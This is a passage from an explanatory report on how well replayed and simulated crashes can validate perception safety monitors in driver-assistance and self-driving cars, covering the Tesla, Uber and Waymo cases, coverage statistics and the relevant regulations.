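A separate Tesla update, announced in April 2025, makes the case harder to interpret. Tesla said this "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for an assessment of whether it would have improved object detection and the system's response in each crash. A favourable answer would be evidence of better perception, but it would not show that the car can tell when its view is poor. A monitor trained on washed-out images might also misjudge images that the new processing has cleaned up, which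 may be why NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds to match.

The last row of the table covers the opposite error, false alarms. A car that brakes whenever fog confuses its cameras is annoying and sometimes dangerous. Raising the alert threshold is an easy fix, but it makes the monitor slower to react to real hazards. NHTSA asked Tesla what tradeoffs it had observed, including changes in the rate of misses. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA has not linked the two cases, but if needless braking does little harm in these cars, Tesla has more room to make the monitor sensitive.

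The letter also names an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Radar would have given Tesla a second source of data to compare with the cameras' data in fog and dust.

### What Tesla has made public

The extended deadline passed on 23 September 2026. By early December no public version of Tesla's answers had appeared, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

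Even when answers are made public, they may reveal little. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret "in perpetuity", including its assessment of an incident and its analysis of how effective FSD is. Tesla argues that competitors could use the information to improve their own vehicles, and that others could use it to damage the brand. It makes the same request for data on 22 reported incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and for data on another eight in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla's request covered the whole of one response, so no public version exists.

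NHTSA can still examine the confidential material, and a company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. But because the material is confidential, other engineers cannot check the three favourable crashes, look for a pattern in the other six or try a different monitor on the same recordings.

### Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash

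Uber's re-run is simpler and better documented. After its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the company ran a newer version of its driving software on the sensor data from the crash and gave the results to the NTSB, which included them in its 2019 report. According to Uber, the new software would have detected and correctly classified the pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

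The figures support the conclusion that the car could have stopped, even without hard braking. At 71 km/h, it covered 88 metres in about 4.5 seconds. Four seconds before impact it was still about 79 metres away, and it could have stopped within that distance by braking at only 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of what hard braking achieves.

The re-run also avoids the usual weakness of log replay, because the new software made the correct classification before any braking. Until then, it was working with the same data that the original car had collected.

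Uber tested a changed driving stack, with no separate monitor to raise an alarm about the old software. The old software had detected an object earlier, 5.6 seconds before impact, so the new version's advantage was that it recognised the object as a pedestrian and tracked her movement. The result is still useful for designing monitors because it shows that the sensor data contained enough information to recognise a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, so a monitor with equally good tracking could in principle have raised an alarm in time for automatic braking.

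The re-run has two limitations. Uber's engineers knew which crash the software had to handle and had changed the parts that failed. They had also removed the one-second delay that guarded against braking for false alarms. Without it, the new software must either raise far fewer false alarms or brake needlessly more often. One crash can't show which happened, and the re-run didn't include a rate of needless braking in ordinary driving.

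### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has tested its software on many more crashes, but these were crashes of human-driven cars. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software in a simulator.

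In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the road user who had started the dangerous situation, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 82% of those crashes and reduced the severity of another 10%. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind, and the result did not change.

The software's perfect score in the first group is largely due to the role it was given. If a crash began because someone sped or ran a red light, software that obeys the rules will usually prevent it by driving normally. The second group is a harder test because the danger comes from outside the car, but even there, the software's success reflects how it predicts, plans and brakes.

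These results are almost irrelevant to perception monitors. None of the vehicles in the original crashes carried Waymo's sensors, so there was no recording to run its perception software on. Any substitute had to be artificial and could contain only the perception errors its designers chose to include. The original crashes were human failures, so there was also no known perception failure to reproduce. The study could therefore succeed without showing how the car would behave if its software missed a lorry or misread a pedestrian.

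### Which results outsiders can check

| | Tesla | Uber | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The monitor | The driving stack | The driver |
| Number of crashes | 9 | 1 | 72 |
| Starting material | Not stated | Sensor data from the crash | Reconstructions of human crashes |
| Who produced the result | Tesla | Uber | Waymo |
| Did the original crash involve a perception failure? | Yes, in at least some cases | Yes | No |
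| Published result | "May have affected" three | Detection distance and braking time | Share of crashes avoided or made less severe |
| Published false-alarm rate in ordinary driving | None | None | None |

Each company produced its own result and had a commercial interest in a good one. The results differ in how much a reader can check. Uber gave a distance and a time, which anyone can compare with the car's known speed and the NTSB's second-by-second record of the original software. Waymo described its method in enough detail for other researchers to criticise it, although they cannot run its software. Tesla gave no number to check except the count of crashes.

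Waymo's study covered 72 crashes and Uber's covered one, but Uber's shows more about perception monitors because it started with a real perception failure and the data that caused it. Tesla has the best material because it has nine real crashes, a monitor that was running in the cars and an updated version to compare with it.

Tesla could also measure false alarms more easily than any academic group, because its customers drive enormous distances with the system engaged. It could publish the results without revealing its software design. For each crash, it would need to report the car's speed and when each version of the monitor first gave a relevant alert. For ordinary driving, it would need to report the number of alerts per thousand kilometres and the share that were unnecessary.

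## How much a caught crash proves

Basing a safety claim on a monitor that catches a recreated crash requires two inferences. The first is that the monitor would have raised the alarm in the actual car, and the second is that it will also catch other failures in future crashes. The same evidence can support one inference well and the other poorly. Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash used the car's own sensor data, which ties it closely to the real event, but it covers only one crash. Two thousand simulated variants of a police report cover far more situations, but possibly none that matches what the car's sensors recorded.

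### From the simulation to the real crash

For a simulated crash to show that a monitor would have caught the real perception failure, the simulation must reproduce that failure with the same cause and timing, and give the monitor the data it would have received in the car. Differences between the simulation and the real world can undermine this evidence by hiding the original failure or creating a new one.

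Showing that an alarm would have prevented a crash also requires a realistic assumption about how the driver would respond. In a car with driver assistance, the person responding to the alarm would be the same person who failed to react to the obstacle. The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired and distracted, so an assumed delay of 2.5 seconds may not apply. Engineers can conclude that an alarm would have left enough time to brake, but not that this driver would have braked in that time.

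### From one crash to future ones

Coverage is the probability that a monitor detects and averts a hazard that has arisen. It is an average over different kinds of hazard, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a monitor averts 90% of dangerous failures on motorways and 40% of those at city junctions. Its measured coverage will be about 65% if half the recreated crashes come from each setting, but its real coverage will be 50% if four out of five future failures happen at junctions.

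In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often a car has to brake for a hazard. They made separate estimates for junctions and the roads between them, and for speeds above and below 54 km/h. They then gave a simulated car the same small chance of overlooking a hazard in one setting at a time. The failures caused more accidents between junctions than at them at higher speeds, but more at junctions at lower speeds. A monitor's score on a list of crashes therefore needs to be weighted by where the car will drive and how fast.

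### What nine crashes can show

Tesla concluded that its updated monitor might have affected three of nine crashes. If we generously assume that it would have prevented all three, its measured coverage is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 70%. That range is too wide to tell whether the monitor is nearly useless or prevents most crashes.

A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. A monitor with coverage *c* catches all of *n* independent crashes with probability *cⁿ*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the lowest coverage that a perfect score leaves plausible:

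*c* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Crashes tested, all caught | Lowest plausible coverage (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

These limits assume that every simulated catch would have been a real one. If one of nine catches was due to a flaw in the simulated images, the true score is eight out of nine and the limit falls from 72% to 57%.

If a monitor catches 200 simulated versions of the Taiwan crash, engineers learn a great deal about how it handles that overturned truck, but their sample is still one crash because variants of the same crash don't count as new ones.

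### Why reported crashes are a poor sample

The formula assumes that the crashes are independent of one another and representative of future failures. Reported crashes are neither.

Some crashes are nearly repeats of others. At both Williston and Delray Beach, a Tesla drove into a lorry crossing the road, so a monitor that would have caught one crash would probably have caught the other. In the extreme case, nine crashes might fall into three groups of three, and the monitor would always catch either all or none of a group. Catching nine out of nine would then be no stronger evidence than catching three out of three, and the lower limit on the monitor's catch rate would fall to 37%.

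Crashes are also unrepresentative because they are the failures that the car's existing protection did not stop. Suppose a car model has 100 dangerous perception failures, of which the original monitor averts 91 and the other nine end in crashes. The manufacturer replays the nine crashes with a new monitor, which catches three. Switching to the new monitor would raise the share of failures averted from 91% to 94% if it also averts the other 91, but would lower it to 88% if it misses six of them. The result on the crashes is three out of nine in both cases, so the manufacturer would have to replay the 91 near misses too to tell which is true.

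### Monitors designed in hindsight

Engineers who know how a crash happened can nearly always design a monitor that catches it. After reading the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash, they could write a rule that raises an alarm whenever an object's label changes three times in two seconds. Because they wrote the rule to catch that crash, its success would confirm that they had understood the timeline, but would be almost no evidence that the rule would catch a future crash.

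Suppose each version of a weak monitor has a 20% chance of catching a particular crash, and engineers try ten versions with different thresholds and settings. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one catches the crash is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A report that mentions only the successful version would make the monitor look much better than it is, even if no one intended to mislead.

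The remedy is to hold some crashes back until the design is final. Engineers have to hold back every variant of those crashes too, since tuning a monitor on one version in effect tunes it on the others. Each held-back crash also works only once, because if the monitor misses it and the engineers adjust the design in response, that crash has become part of the design process.

Few crashes are well documented, so holding some back for testing leaves few for design. Of the ten crashes graded here as established or probable perception failures, a team might design with six and hold back four. Even if the monitor caught all four, its coverage could plausibly be as low as 47%. The team could instead tune the monitor on nine crashes, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each crash has been used once as the test. That works when a computer does the tuning, but not when people who have read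 about all ten crashes choose the design. Monitors that use a language model have a similar problem, because the model's training data may include news reports of the crash.

A company can separate the crashes it uses for design from those it uses for testing more cleanly by date. If it freezes a version of its monitor in January and tests that version on crashes that happen later, nobody can have designed the monitor around those crashes.

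### Coverage depends on the driving software

There is a tempting shortcut for estimating a car's safety. Engineers measure how often the driving software creates a dangerous situation, measure the monitor's coverage separately in simulation, and combine them:

crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

If the software creates one dangerous situation every 100,000 km and the monitor catches 90% of them, the car should crash once every million kilometres. When the company improves the software, it would only need to measure again how often the software creates dangerous situations.

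*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution "illusory" because a monitor's coverage depends on which mistakes the software makes. Suppose a monitor averts 90% of easy failures, such as missing a van in clear view, and 20% of hard ones, such as missing a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van. The table gives the number of failures over the same distance for an old version of the driving software and two possible new ones.

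| | Old software | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard failures | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All failures | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Failures averted by the monitor | 76 | 13 | 15 |
| Coverage | 76% | 43% | 38% |
| Crashes | 24 | 17 | 25 |

Version A removes most of the easy failures and leaves the hard ones. The car becomes safer, but coverage drops from 76% to 43% even though the monitor is the same. An engineer who relied on the old coverage figure would expect about 7 crashes, when the actual number is 17. Version B also has far fewer failures than the old software, but the car crashes slightly more often because the monitor can do little about the kind of failure that has become more common.

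Terrosi and colleagues produced both effects in CARLA. They trained a neural network to drive, saved it at five stages of training, and tested each saved version on 2,400 trips, which ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the recorded actions with a lidar-based safety monitor that could brake, but only in the last two seconds before the original crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and removed the hazard the monitor was being tested on.

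| Lightest traffic | Second stage of training | Fifth stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The extra training cut the software's crash rate without the monitor by 42%, but the car was no safer with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the later software crashed 26% less often than the earlier software when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the later software crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. An estimate based on the coverage measured on the earlier software would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

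These figures do not carry over to real cars. Even the best version of the simulated car crashed about once every 3.4 km in light traffic, and all five versions came from one course of training. Coverage was not always lower when the driving was better, since both got worse between the second and third stages. The monitor also guarded against any dangerous action, not just perception failures. The experiment does show that coverage can change a great deal when only the driving software changes, so a manufacturer cannot assume that it stays constant.

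Engineers need the perception software that was in the car to reproduce the original failure, but they need the software that cars use now to predict future crashes. Uber's later software, for example, keeps an object's history when its label changes, so a monitor that caught the Tempe failure by watching for label changes would be much less useful with that software. Engineers can run both versions, but if the new software handles the crash scenario correctly, there is no failure for the monitor to catch, and the run doesn't measure the monitor's coverage.

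### Why replay is still worth doing

Road testing alone would take too long. Popov and colleagues estimate that matching the average German driver means having fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours, and that showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 accident-free hours, or 34 years of non-stop driving by one car. A recreated crash tests the monitor in conditions known to be capable of killing someone, unlike most hazards that engineers invent for a test.

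Replay is much better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. If a company states that its monitor detects every stationary vehicle in the car's lane, a single faithful recreation in which the monitor misses one disproves the claim. The crash does not have to be representative, because the claim covers every case. A miss counts more against the monitor if its designers had already studied the crash, because that made the test easier. If a monitor catches none of nine independent crashes, it probably catches fewer than 28% of crashes like those.

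A monitor that misses a failure in simulation might have caught it in the real crash. For example, a monitor that compares camera and radar might miss a simulated truck only because the simulated radar return was too weak. Before rejecting the monitor, engineers should check that the signals it relies on were realistic.

Recreated crashes are also useful as regression tests, which check that a software change has not broken something that used to work. The company keeps every recreated crash and runs each new version of the monitor on all of them. Engineers designed the monitor with these crashes in mind, but that doesn't matter here because the test only checks whether an old weakness has returned. A new version that reduces false alarms but no longer catches the Philadelphia crash would fail before it reached any cars. The driving software also affects the result, so a change to it is another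 reason to rerun the whole set.

### Testing beyond the recorded crash

The simplest way to extend the test is to change one detail of the crash at a time until the monitor stops catching it. If it catches a stopped car at 80 km/h and misses it at 120 km/h, engineers can test 100 km/h, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Five such runs locate the limit to within about 1 km/h, as long as the result changes only once between 80 and 120 km/h. Engineers can do the same for the obstacle's distance, its brightness or the height of the sun.

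Engineers can also vary the perception error. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the smallest errors that would make a simulated car crash. Their method, developed at the British self-driving company Five AI, has four steps:

1. Delete each vehicle in turn from perception's output for the whole drive, and keep those whose absence causes a collision.
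2. Shorten the gap by repeated halving, first moving its start later and then its end earlier, to find a brief gap that still causes the collision.
3. Restore some of the deleted detections at random and add small errors of position and direction.
4. Keep a change only if it improves perception's score and the car still crashes, then repeat from step 3.

They tried this with two planners in five CARLA scenarios. They first adjusted the system until it completed 100 random samples of realistic detector errors in each scenario without a collision. The search still found errors that caused a collision in all five. In a left turn across traffic, the second step produced a collision with 48 missed detections. The random search reduced that to one missed detection among 390, with the other vehicles misplaced by an average of 6 cm. Perception scored 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure, better than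 the real detector usually does. Following another car in its lane was harder to disrupt, and the subtlest error found there included 63 missed detections.

For a recreated crash, the second step is valuable by itself because it shows how short a gap in detection is enough to cause the collision, and therefore how quickly a monitor must react. The subtler errors are hard for monitors to catch. For example, a check that reports a fault only when two detectors place an object at least 2.5 metres apart would miss a shift of 6 cm. However, Sadeghi and colleagues did not test any monitors, and their method cannot test one that examines images because it alters the list of objects, not the images.

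The search also doesn't show how often such errors happen. The errors were fairly likely under a statistical model of the detector, but small random changes to them usually prevented the crash. The failure rate depends on the combined probability of all the errors that cause a crash, and Sadeghi and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate this in practice. They compare their method to fuzzing, in which programmers feed software large numbers of odd inputs to find bugs. Catching 80% of the errors found this way therefore doesn't show that a monitor would catch 80% of errors on the road.

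Shadow running supplies the frequencies that a recreated crash cannot. The monitor runs alongside the current driving software in cars on real roads, receiving real sensor data and recording its alarms, but it does not warn anyone or apply the brakes. Every kilometre adds data on the false-alarm rate. Engineers can find many missed detections afterwards by working backwards through the recordings. If perception first reports a parked van at 20 metres, the recording will show whether the van was already in plain view at 60.

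Like log replay, shadow running cannot show what would have happened after an alarm. Dangerous failures are also rare. At one failure per 100,000 km, a company would have to record 2.9 million km to expect 29 of them. A thousand cars driving 100 km a day would cover that in a month, but few research groups have that many cars. Shadow running can instead estimate how common each kind of failure is, while simulation estimates the monitor's coverage for each kind. Weighting the coverage estimates by how often each kind occurs gives an overall figure.

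### What the rules require of simulation evidence

Current standards and regulations deal mainly with whether a simulation is credible, and much less with how many crashes or scenarios are a large enough sample.

UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The scope published by the standards supplier GlobalSpec includes the effects of imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models. But UL says the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so it does not specify a minimum coverage for a monitor.

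The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are in force and provide for criteria to assess results from "virtual toolchains", meaning the simulator together with its models and supporting software. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, has an appendix on judging the credibility of these toolchains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026), the main change was to lift the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved. Separate UN rules for driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contain their own principles for assessing virtual toolchains.

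The UN's vehicle standards forum approved new rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations notice (2026), those countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185. It was therefore not yet in force in early December, and it will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

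The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft global regulation is built around a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that both sets of rules rely more on safety management and monitoring after approval than on strict tests. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* says the draft requires manufacturers to document their simulator's limits, assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. It says the draft sets no minimum level of realism but requires quality in proportion to the risk. London works for a company that sells simulation software and so has an interest in stressing these duties.

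In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists advanced testing methods as a possible chapter, with public comments open until July 2027.

The UN's draft guidance comes closest to addressing whether a result will hold for future crashes. According to the text on GlobalAutoRegs, it would let an official assessor ask for changes to the tested scenarios, such as different starting conditions, to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. These changes would partly guard against tuning in hindsight if the manufacturer had not seen them in advance. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).
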